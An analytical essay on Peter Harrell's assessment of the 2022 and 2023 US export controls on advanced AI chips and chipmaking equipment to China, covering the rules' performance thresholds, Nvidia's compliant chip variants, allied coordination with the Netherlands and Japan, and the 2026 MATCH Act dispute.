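# Peter Harrell's analysis of the October 2022 and October 2023 US chip export controls on China

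## The October 2022 rules and Harrell's part in the debate

The Commerce Department issued the US chip export controls on China on October 7, 2022 and tightened them in October 2023. They restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of chipmaking equipment. Export controls legally require exporters to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The rules are still changing. In November 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' podcast *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls* discussed a new Commerce rule meant to close some of the gaps that China had exploited.

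Peter Harrell, a lawyer who worked in the White House when the October 2022 rule came out, has since argued publicly that the design of the chip export controls is broadly right.

### Linked chips and their suppliers

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings as the model processes enormous amounts of data. One chip would take far too long, so developers split the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. If the links between them are slow, the processors sit idle. A training chip therefore needs both fast calculation and high interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. A games console chip may calculate very fast but still be a poor choice for training, because it works alone.

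Few firms design chips of this kind, and the leaders in 2022 were two American companies, Nvidia and AMD. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. This was partly because of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Customers who leave Nvidia have to solve many hard software problems that CUDA already handles. Chip designers everywhere also depend on specialised design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, all headquartered in the United States, though Siemens of Germany owns Mentor Graphics.

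A chip factory, or fab, coats a thin wafer of silicon, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light and etches the pattern into switches called transistors. The work can take two months and thousands of steps, and a single machine can cost more than a hundred million dollars. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a survey of the rule for international lawyers, the United States made only 12 percent of the world's chips and none of the most advanced ones. But American firms supply many of the machines, as do ASML and ASM International in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. CSIS found no advanced fab that could do without US technology, and many need the American supplier's engineers on site to keep the machines running. Such technology is a chokepoint, meaning a product or step in a supply chain that a few suppliers dominate and that the targeted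 country cannot soon replace.

### From named firms to a whole country

Before 2022, Washington mostly controlled chip exports to China buyer by buyer. Its main tool was the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. In 2015 BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build supercomputers that BIS believed were being used for nuclear weapons work. Intel stopped selling high-end Xeon processors directly to the university. CSIS reports that shell companies kept buying them and that the university built new supercomputers with the same banned line of chips. Passing controlled goods from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one is called diversion.

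In May 2019 the Trump administration put the telecommunications company Huawei on the list. The formal ground was Huawei's evasion of sanctions on Iran, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls*. But in *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell* (2024), Harrell says the purpose was to erode Huawei's growing place in international telecommunications networks. In August 2020 the administration tightened the restrictions on chips that foreign manufacturers made for Huawei with US technology. In December 2020 it listed SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for supporting military modernisation.

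These controls had mixed results. The ones on the defence university failed, while the ones on Huawei forced its chip design arm, HiSilicon, out of the market for several years. This is probably because a shell company can buy a boxed processor and pass it on, whereas HiSilicon needed a foreign factory to make its own designs, and the factories depended on their American machines. The 2022 rule reflected both lessons. It was a country-wide control, meaning that it applied to every buyer in China, and it also covered foreign factories. Harrell considers the move to country-wide control an important strategic pivot.

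At the end of August 2022, the Commerce Department notified Nvidia and AMD of restrictions on selling their high-end processors to China. Critics objected that this would shift Nvidia's Chinese revenue to Chinese chip designers, which had lacked customers and could now grow into real competitors. CSIS agreed that a ban on chips alone would have made little sense, but pointed out that the October 7 rule also restricted the means by which Chinese firms could get their own designs made.

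### The parts of the rule

The chip test is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule itself. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- a processing score of 4,800 or more, where the score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation;
- interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions over all its connections to other chips, except volatile memory.

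The later rule calls the processing score total processing performance (TPP). The score multiplies speed by bit length to put different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a 16-bit operation handles longer numbers than an 8-bit one. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. Summaries that give the threshold simply as 300 trillion operations are therefore right only for 16-bit work. If a chip can calculate at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. BIS used the manufacturer's highest advertised speed rather than a measured one. It also covered any chip that a user could program up to the bandwidth limit, so a seller could not avoid the rule by shipping a fast chip with a slow setting.

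The control covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with a score of 10,000 and a bandwidth of 500 gigabytes per second stayed outside it. This spared powerful chips meant for single machines, but it also meant designers could avoid the control by lowering a chip's bandwidth. The October 2023 update dropped the bandwidth condition. BIS reviewed licence applications for controlled chips under a "presumption of denial", with no exception for a Western company's data centre in China, so the licence requirement was close to a ban in practice.

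A separate control covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and the volume equals about 6,400 square feet of racks six and a half feet high. An exporter who knew that a chip or computer would go into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the chip was well below the 4,800 threshold. So a buyer could not lawfully assemble a supercomputer from a larger number of weaker American chips, at least not with the seller's knowledge.

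For manufacturing, BIS worked in two ways. It added to the control list eleven types of deposition equipment, which lay down the very thin films of metal inside a chip. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that only American firms made these tools. BIS also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help to develop or produce chips at a fab in China working at or beyond these limits:

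| Type of chip | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculates | Non-planar transistors, or a 16/14-nanometre process or smaller |
| DRAM | Holds data while a computer is working | 18-nanometre half-pitch or less |
| NAND | Stores data when the power is off | 128 layers or more |

Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon's surface instead of lying flat in it, and half-pitch measures how closely a memory chip packs its features. If an exporter did not know how advanced a Chinese fab was, it still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment and related materials, software and technology. Applications for Chinese-owned fabs faced the presumption of denial. BIS decided case by case on applications for fabs in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries.

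These limits applied to chips that China was already producing. SMIC was making 14-nanometre logic chips and YMTC, a memory company, was making advanced NAND. CSIS read the rule as an attempt to put those production lines out of business. Estevez stressed that China could keep making chips at 28 nanometres and above, the sort used in washing machines. Another provision restricted parts for building chipmaking equipment in China, to prevent Chinese firms from copying the tools they could no longer buy.

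The rule also required a licence before "US persons", meaning both individuals and companies, could ship, service or help to supply equipment for the advanced fabs, even equipment with no American content. BIS relied on an existing power to restrict Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. Until then, that power had generally applied only when a person knew of the forbidden use, but BIS argued that China's mixing of civilian and military industry made the use hard to know. Within weeks, American executives and engineers at Chinese chip companies resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts. Estevez admitted that he did not know how many, and said that he had not been "trying to go after the billing clerk".

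The last part is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Under the October rule, a foreign-made chip needs a US licence if it passes the performance test, there is knowledge that it is bound for China, and it was produced either directly from specified US technology or software or in a plant with a major component that was. Estevez gave the example of a Chinese-designed AI chip that its owner had planned to have made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC could no longer make the chip and sell it back to the owner.

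BIS wrote a similar provision for supercomputers and a stricter one, which applied regardless of a chip's performance, for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. These included the defence university, seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. CSIS was surprised that Cambricon, a capable designer of AI chips, was not among the 28.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the rules took effect in three stages over two weeks: the equipment controls on October 7, the limits on US persons on October 12, and the chip and supercomputer controls on October 21. A temporary licence, valid until April 7, 2023, let foreign companies continue to assemble and test controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

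### The government's reasons

In the rule's text, BIS gave military and human rights grounds for the controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems, design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. It also cited China's announced intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. Estevez called the actions "purely about national security" and denied any aim of economic destruction. When a Carnegie scholar asked whether he weighed the damage to China's civilian economy, he replied that it could be a consideration but that national security would override it.

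Three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, had stated a broader aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he dropped the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

These aims call for different evidence. Judging whether the rules keep American chips out of weapons laboratories requires tracking where the chips end up, while judging Sullivan's lead requires measuring the gap between the two countries' industries. A rule could widen that gap while smuggled chips still reached the Chinese army, or keep the army short of American chips while Chinese manufacturers caught up. The Chinese government called the controls "technological bullying" and opened a dispute at the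 World Trade Organization in December 2022.

### Peter Harrell

Harrell's background is in sanctions. He served on the State Department's policy planning staff from 2009 to 2012, and then as deputy assistant secretary for counter threat finance and sanctions until 2014, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Peter Harrell*. From 2015 he practised law and advised companies on complying with sanctions, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Peter Harrell*. In January 2021 he joined the White House as senior director for international economics, a joint post in the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, and stayed through 2022. He was then a nonresident fellow at Carnegie, and by 2026 he was a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations.

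Harrell served in the administration that issued the first rule, but that does not mean he wrote it. His biographies list work on supply chains, foreign investment screening and export controls against Russia, but not the China chip rule. Lawfare's introduction to an interview with him describes his White House work more generally as covering export controls and investment restrictions. Alongside his Carnegie fellowship, he worked as an attorney, advising companies and investors on legal, regulatory and geopolitical risks. He told the commission in 2024 that he was speaking only for himself.

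His main public statements on economic policy towards China include:

- February 2023: testimony to the House Financial Services Committee.
- May 16, 2024: testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, his fullest account of the chip controls.
- September 16, 2026: *Testimony From Peter Harrell on Tools to Counter the CCP's Industrial Policy*, to the House Select Committee on China, mainly about imports.

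In the interview that Lawfare introduced, Harrell and Nazak Nikakhtar, who had led BIS under Trump, spoke to the podcast ChinaTalk about US competition policy after the election.

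## Why Harrell thinks the design is sound: a clear aim, country-wide scope, chokepoints and allies

In May 2024 Harrell told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that the chip controls "have the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy". He meant that the controls had a clear objective and a scope officials could enforce, that they focused on products China could not readily make itself, and that allies withheld the same products. He did not estimate how far the controls had set China back, so his argument depends on whether this design makes sense.

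### Delay as the aim

Harrell describes the objective of the controls as slowing the development of China's semiconductor and AI technologies. He accepts this aim because both technologies have civilian and military uses, but he does not want to end trade with China. In *Combatting the Economic Threat from China*, Harrell (2023) warned the House Financial Services Committee that a broad decoupling would be extraordinarily expensive for both countries.

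Some supporters of the controls now want to deny China the computing power that the most advanced AI requires, rather than just delay its progress. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes this argument to the AI company Anthropic and to many "tech hawks". They think that AI systems may soon build their successors without human help, and that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power. On this view, the key measure is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement could double the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, the ratio would fall from a peak of 7 in 2027 to 5 or even 3 by 2030.

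Harrell's aim is more modest. By his standard, the controls have worked if China's army gets a given capability five years late, even if Chinese companies keep training good models in the meantime. He also says that export controls should preserve "a significant military and technological edge over Beijing", but there he is describing controls on many technologies together, and he sets no target for computing power.

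The modest aim of slowing China is easier to defend, but almost any delay would meet it if nobody says how many years are enough. Cold War officials did try to put numbers on the effect of export controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort. He thought controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that chip controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

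### Weakening an army instead of threatening it

Harrell doubts that Washington could deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan by holding export controls in reserve and threatening to impose them. In late 2021 and early 2022 the United States and its G7 allies threatened Russia with sanctions and export controls, and Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine anyway. Harrell fears that Xi Jinping would likewise see such measures as "a price to be paid" for a military objective he thought essential. He accepts, though, that such threats can change Chinese behaviour in other matters.

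Russia is only one case, though, and its decision has more than one possible explanation. At the February 2023 hearing, Eric Lorber, a former Treasury adviser on sanctions, said Russia's leaders may not have believed that the West would impose crippling sanctions, may have thought they could weather them, or may have accepted the damage (House Financial Services Committee, *Combatting the Economic Threat from China*, 2023). Harrell's inference relies mostly on the last explanation. If Russia's leaders didn't believe the threat, one that Beijing took seriously might still work. But Lorber also pointed out that the United States has never waged an aggressive sanctions campaign against an economy the size of China's, which would give Beijing some reason for disbelief too.

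Harrell thinks the fear of losing or of getting stuck in a long war is what deters Beijing. Export controls add to that fear only if they weaken China's army, so Washington has to impose them years before a crisis, while the weapons are still in development. He takes some encouragement from the campaign to restrict Russia's imports. He cites Kyiv School of Economics figures showing that in late 2023, after a sharp fall and a partial recovery, Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" were about 10 percent below pre-war levels and its imports of critical components about 29 percent below. These are not large reductions for such a sweeping campaign, but Russia was able to turn to China for replacements, and China has no comparable supplier of advanced chips.

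This fits Harrell's wider view of economic pressure. *Peter Harrell on a More "Targeted" Trade Strategy* (2024), a post on a trade-law blog, quotes his *Foreign Affairs* essay "How to China-Proof the Global Economy", which argues that Washington should accept "that the Xi regime will not change" and stop designing its economic policies to change it. The blogger disagrees, and thinks that working with allies through the World Trade Organization could still bring incremental progress. The disagreement matters more for tariffs than for chip controls, because a tariff meant as leverage fails if Beijing refuses to bargain, while export controls can limit chipmaking by keeping machines out of China whatever Beijing decides.

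### A whole country instead of a list of firms

Harrell's case for country-wide controls starts with the difficulty of tracking who uses the chips once they are in China. The Chinese market is opaque, so diversion between companies is hard to detect. China also pursues a strategy of civil-military fusion, under which civilian firms and the armed forces share technology and information. Even if an American official correctly judges that a buyer is a civilian company, someone else could be using the chips a year later.

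Harrell gave Huawei as his example at a January 2024 hearing, published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024). He said that after the Trump administration restricted exports to the company, China set up "lots of front companies" to get the technology, and that this was why the Biden administration moved to controlling chips for China as a whole. Huawei is a slightly awkward example because the Trump administration's restrictions seriously damaged it. The defence university and its shell companies are a better one.

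The preference for country-wide rules was bipartisan. Clete Willems, an economic official in Trump's White House, took the same view in his written testimony to the February 2023 hearing, *Combatting the Economic Threat from China* (2023). He wrote that controls on named entities had let China shift production to companies the controls didn't name.

Harrell would still keep the Entity List to call out particular firms' harmful activities and to restrict exports to Chinese companies operating in third countries, such as those in Southeast Asia, where a rule about shipments to China may not reach them. The Commerce Department used the list in much this way in November 2026, when it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities, according to Rhodium Group.

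The argument from civil-military fusion has no obvious stopping point. If any Chinese company may end up helping the army, so may almost any useful product. CoCom ran into the same problem. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, one Pentagon report argued for controlling even commercial computers because their widespread use improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. More recently, Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer cited China's general economic strength in concluding that "We've got to stop everything going to China."

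Harrell does not go nearly that far. He endorses Sullivan's formula of a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict controls on a few technologies. But he also wants officials to look for chokepoints across the White House's list of 18 critical and emerging technologies, and then in traditional defence industries such as aerospace. Even if they controlled only some of what they found, the yard would be fairly big. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts this kind of growth and argues that it weakens enforcement, because officials have more licences to judge and allies have more sales to lose.

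### Money and know-how

Harrell applies the same reasoning to investment. In February 2023 he told the House Financial Services Committee that, even with the new export controls, no tool "clearly provides an authority" to review American investment in Chinese semiconductor companies. An American firm could therefore fund a Chinese company that was trying to develop its own chipmaking tools or chip designs. The qualifier "clearly" is important because Richard Ashooh of Lam Research, an American toolmaker, told the same hearing that the export regulations had recently defined "support by U.S. persons" to include financing. He thought the government could use this definition to limit some investments without a new regime.

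President Biden addressed the gap more directly in August 2023 with an executive order on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, AI and quantum computing. In January 2024 Harrell urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to put such restrictions into law. He gave the hypothetical example of a venture capitalist who is barred from shipping a chipmaking tool to China. Export controls on technology would not stop that investor from putting $20 million into a Chinese start-up building the same tool, then helping it recruit talent and make contacts in the industry.

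Harrell wanted the investment rules to cover whole sectors, because a list of forbidden companies would require the government to know every problematic firm in advance. He gave the example of SenseTime, a Chinese surveillance company that attracted American investment as early as 2017, although the US government understood only in 2019 that it was engaged in surveillance in Xinjiang. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security advisor, agreed. He said that only about 68 companies had been added to the existing list of those closed to American investors, while many times more Chinese entities were helping to modernise the army.

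Representative Brad Sherman doubted that stopping the money would achieve much. China earns about a third of a trillion dollars a year from its trade surplus with the United States, he said, so a promising start-up can raise its $20 million at home. He wanted instead to stop the technical help that comes with the money.

Harrell's venture capitalist example largely answers this objection, because such an investor brings advice and contacts. But in a 2024 interview with ChinaTalk, Harrell supported covering passive private investments of more than a million dollars. A passive investor supplies little except cash, so Sherman's objection is harder to answer in that case. Harrell argued that no other tool covered these investments and that American dollars should not fund AI development in China. He left out publicly traded shares, for which the government already had a sanctions list.

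### Five suppliers

A chokepoint is useful only while the target country cannot buy the product elsewhere, so the other countries that make it must withhold it too. In February 2023 Harrell said that effective controls on high-end semiconductors needed only the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to take part. Including more countries, he argued, would add possible "spoilers" but no leverage. He praised the Biden administration for assembling "bespoke groupings" of this kind, each fitted to a particular risk.

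Harrell was trying to avoid an arrangement like Wassenaar, CoCom's looser successor, which has 42 participating countries and leaves each licensing decision to the member concerned. Russia, a member, has obstructed updates to the control lists, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Ashooh also favoured a smaller group, but he wanted a permanent one with an agreed system instead of ad hoc deals over semiconductors. Harrell's *Foreign Affairs* essay came close to this by proposing a club of countries that would both develop critical technologies and regulate their export to China.

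Harrell's five jurisdictions are probably enough to control the most advanced chips and the finished machines that make them, but they look less adequate for components. Willems pointed out that Chinese toolmakers could freely buy critical subsystems from firms in Asia and Europe and build them into their own equipment, and some of those firms may be outside the five jurisdictions. Countries that make no chips can also resell them. Rhodium Group notes that the Commerce rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia. The five jurisdictions can cut off the supply of a product, but they need help from many other governments to track it after export.

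CoCom, whose members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, is the obvious historical test of whether such a group can hold together. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the embargo was narrow. During the détente of the 1970s, its members won thousands of exceptions each year. Then Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, which the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier refused, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. A chokepoint that several countries share is liable to fail in this way, because each seller has a reason to hold back only while the others do.

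*Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that export controls on China will run into more trouble than those on the Soviet Union did. China poses a more diffuse threat to America's allies and is far more important to them commercially. It is also much better at absorbing the foreign technology it obtains, so the chokepoints are likely to weaken as its own firms improve.

Harrell's coalition has some advantages over CoCom. It is smaller, and three of its members dominate the supply of advanced chipmaking equipment, while CoCom tried to control everything from computers to power-generating machinery. The study treats semiconductors as about the best case for exploiting a chokepoint, but it still casts doubt on whether the coalition will last, because the pressure on it continues for decades.

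### Acting before the allies

Washington issued the October 2022 rule before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to anything similar. Willems told the February 2023 hearing that he could not see why. He wrote that right after the rule came out, Dutch and Japanese companies suggested it would help their business in China, while American companies expected substantial harm.

By the time of the hearing, the Netherlands and Japan had reportedly agreed to join, but Willems thought this might prove a "Pyrrhic victory" unless their rules matched the American ones. If they didn't restrict what their citizens could do, Chinese companies could hire away Dutch and Japanese experts. If they controlled only a fixed list of tools, newer tools would not be covered. And without limits on re-export, a machine could reach China through a third country.

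Harrell replied to this criticism in 2024, arguing that allies may refuse to act, for domestic political reasons, until they see that the United States has done so. He said Washington "should not be afraid to act first" as long as it is actively negotiating and has a plausible strategy for bringing allies in.

Events up to then gave him a fair amount of support. The Dutch and Japanese decisions came within about four months of the American rule, and their equipment controls took effect later in 2023, after Chinese chipmakers had rushed to stock up. This does not show that acting first was necessary, since longer talks first might have produced the same agreement. Willems was also right that the allies' rules would leave gaps. Harrell conceded that the allies had not stopped their citizens from servicing chipmaking equipment already in China. This is a serious omission because a ban on new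 sales hurts a factory much less if its existing machines are still maintained.

Washington had also weakened its own case. In the 2024 ChinaTalk interview, Nazak Nikakhtar complained that the United States was asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up sales while it approved a high percentage of licences to supply Huawei. Harrell agreed that tough rules with many loopholes make it harder to persuade allies to accept controls that cost their companies money. Going first persuades allies only if they see the United States giving up sales too. By that standard, the Trump administration did not help its case in August 2025, when it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on critical minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

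The servicing gap was still disputed in late 2026. Trump administration officials had negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands in 2025 over maintenance by Tokyo Electron and ASML staff. In April 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the MATCH Act, which would go further. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the bill targets immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type than ASML's most advanced, and support for equipment already in China. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), it allows 150 days to establish whether allies have adopted comparable controls. If they have not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment without their consent.

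The Dutch government formally rejected the proposal in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", as quoted in Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense* (2026). Chen writes for *Global Times*, a Chinese state media outlet with a strong incentive to emphasize a quarrel among America's allies, but IO+, a Dutch outlet, confirms the opposition.

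CoCom's history suggests that the quarrel could do real damage. During the Cold War, Washington grew frustrated with its allies' enforcement and imposed controls on the allies themselves, which caused political crises in its alliances. Harrell did not rule out coercion in 2024, when he suggested that the United States could authorise sanctions on companies that sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China from countries outside the American-backed controls. But the Netherlands already takes part in those controls, and it objects that Washington would now decide how far Dutch controls must go. In late November its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the main priority was to remove the MATCH Act from the annual US defence bill, because its inclusion there had made it much more likely to pass soon.

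## The October 2023 update and how Harrell would keep the rules effective

While Washington was still negotiating with its allies over chipmaking equipment, the American company Nvidia found a legal way around the October 2022 rule, which stopped it from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence. Within months of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers two modified versions, the A800 and H800, which kept most of the originals' computing power but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The slower data exchange put them outside the rule's chip test, so neither needed a licence.

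The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the bandwidth limit. The A800 has the same score, but Nvidia cut its links to 400 gigabytes per second.

The slower links limited AI training less than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had hoped. In its 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the control with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". These chips probably come close because developers can arrange the work so that chips exchange less data, or keep calculating while they wait for it. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) reports that the A800 was a top seller in China until the rules changed.

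### The 2023 test

On October 17, 2023, BIS dropped the bandwidth condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. This covered the A800 and H800, but buyers could still have used more chips that each scored slightly lower. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks officials wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600. That threshold alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control.

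BIS's solution was to add a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimetres. The area includes all the logic dies with non-planar transistors, but leaves out separate stacks of memory. Newer designs generally do more calculation in each square millimetre, so density roughly measures how advanced a chip is. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the rule has these lines, and the strictest one that a chip meets applies:

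| Requirement for sale to China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, with a presumption of denial | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence, with a presumption of denial | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Under the notification procedure, the seller tells the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about the planned export. The government then has 25 days to decide whether the sale may proceed or needs a licence, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Chips not meant for data centres are free of this control below a total processing performance of 4,800 and need only a notification above it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, needed a notification.

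Suppose a designer cut an A100 in half. Each half would score 2,496, below the 4,800 threshold, but would still need a licence because its area would also halve, leaving its density at about 6.04. A quarter of an A100 would score 1,248 and would not need one. However, a seller could not put four of those quarters on one circuit board without a licence, because BIS tests the combined total for all the chips on a board.

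The figures for Nvidia's main chips show what changed:

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (gigabytes per second) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 400 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | About 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

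The H20 came after the update, and Nvidia designed it to comply with the Biden-era limits, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025). It performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the notification threshold of 2,400. The remaining threshold covers any chip that scores 1,600 or more and has a density, or score divided by die area, of at least 3.2. The H20 is a cut-down H100 with a die of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is only about 2.9. With the same score on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, it would have needed a notification.

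On the day BIS released the rule, Tim Fist, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, pointed out that a designer could lower a chip's performance density by adding excess silicon, because the area used to calculate it covers all the logic on the chip (CNAS 2023). The H20 comes close to doing that, because its die is as big as the H100's but performs much less calculation. And since BIS no longer limited bandwidth, Nvidia could give the H20 links as fast as the H100's.

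### More countries and more machines

The 2022 chip control applied only to China and Macau. The update added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS presumes that it will deny licences for countries under a US arms embargo and approve them for the rest, unless the buyer belongs to a company from an embargoed country.

The update also requires exporters to get a licence to sell a controlled chip anywhere in the world if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. CSET gives the example of an H100 bound for Saudi Arabia. BIS would probably refuse a licence if the buyer were a subsidiary of Alibaba but approve one if it were a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention in this way. The rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting time on chips that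 somebody else owned.

The October 2023 update required foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips use. BIS also added two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, to the Entity List.

BIS added several dozen items of chipmaking equipment to the controls, including tools for etching, deposition and wet chemical processing. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) explains that most of these additions were meant to match the new Japanese and Dutch restrictions, but that the American rule was stricter than the Dutch one for some lithography machines.

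The Dutch and American rules differed on how precisely a machine had to position a wafer to be controlled. Chipmakers can print very fine features with an older lithography machine by splitting the pattern into several exposures, but each exposure has to line up with the last. The Dutch controlled immersion machines accurate to 1.5 nanometres or better. The Americans extended the limit to 2.4 nanometres, which brought in two older ASML models, the NXT:1970Ci and NXT:1980Di. BIS claimed jurisdiction over such machines if they had any American content at all, but made an exception for exporting countries that adopted equivalent controls.

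In *All In*, an analysis for Rhodium Group, Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) explain why this matters more for AI chips than for phone chips. Repeated exposures create more chances for error, and each error ruins a larger share of the wafer when the dies are large. In their example, about 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors fit on a wafer, so 20 random defects leave 97 percent working. Only 66 A100s fit, so 20 defects leave 70 percent working. A Chinese factory with older machines could therefore make good phone chips long before it could make AI chips at a reasonable cost.

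### Is repeated revision a strength?

Harrell told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2024 that he saw the repeated expansion of the controls as "a strength, not a weakness". He thinks export controls will almost always develop like this. Starting with a fairly narrow set lets officials find out what works, close the gaps they discover and reduce the risk of unintended consequences, which could be serious because China's economy is so large. His testimony does not discuss the numerical thresholds, so his support for revising the rules is not an endorsement of 4,800 or 5.92 as the right place to draw a line.

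Harrell's point about unintended consequences has good support, although much of the evidence concerns the 2022 rule's restriction on US persons, which was broad from the start. According to Rhodium Group's *All In*, the restriction set off an overnight scramble for licences by the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. In 2023 BIS made exceptions for Americans working for companies from the United States and closely allied countries, so revision allowed it to loosen rules that did needless damage as well as to tighten them. BIS had published the 2022 rule as an interim one because it knew there might be unintended effects, and it then answered 43 public comments on 78 topics.

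The argument about gaps is weaker. Nvidia exposed the bandwidth gap within months, but BIS did not close it until a year after the first rule. Greg Allen of CSIS told a House panel in April 2025 that the delay had given China time to buy large numbers of H800s, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025). Harrell could fairly reply that this is a reason to revise the rules faster. But BIS spent part of the year consulting its technical advisory committees, and it would have been hard to get their advice without some of the delay.

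Gradual tightening may also help Chinese industry adapt. ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, a podcast episode from December 2024, compares the controls to removing puzzle pieces one at a time, and argues that this suits a country trying to replace each piece with its own. That month's controls restricted equipment for making high-bandwidth memory and added 140 entities to the Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. High-bandwidth memory was already important to AI chips in 2022, so Chinese buyers had two years to prepare.

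Goujon and Kleinhans took a more favourable view in November 2023. They read the update as a message to chip designers: "don't even bother" developing a high-performance chip for China, because the rules will catch up. AMD had been considering versions of its chips for China, and they thought the update had ended those plans.

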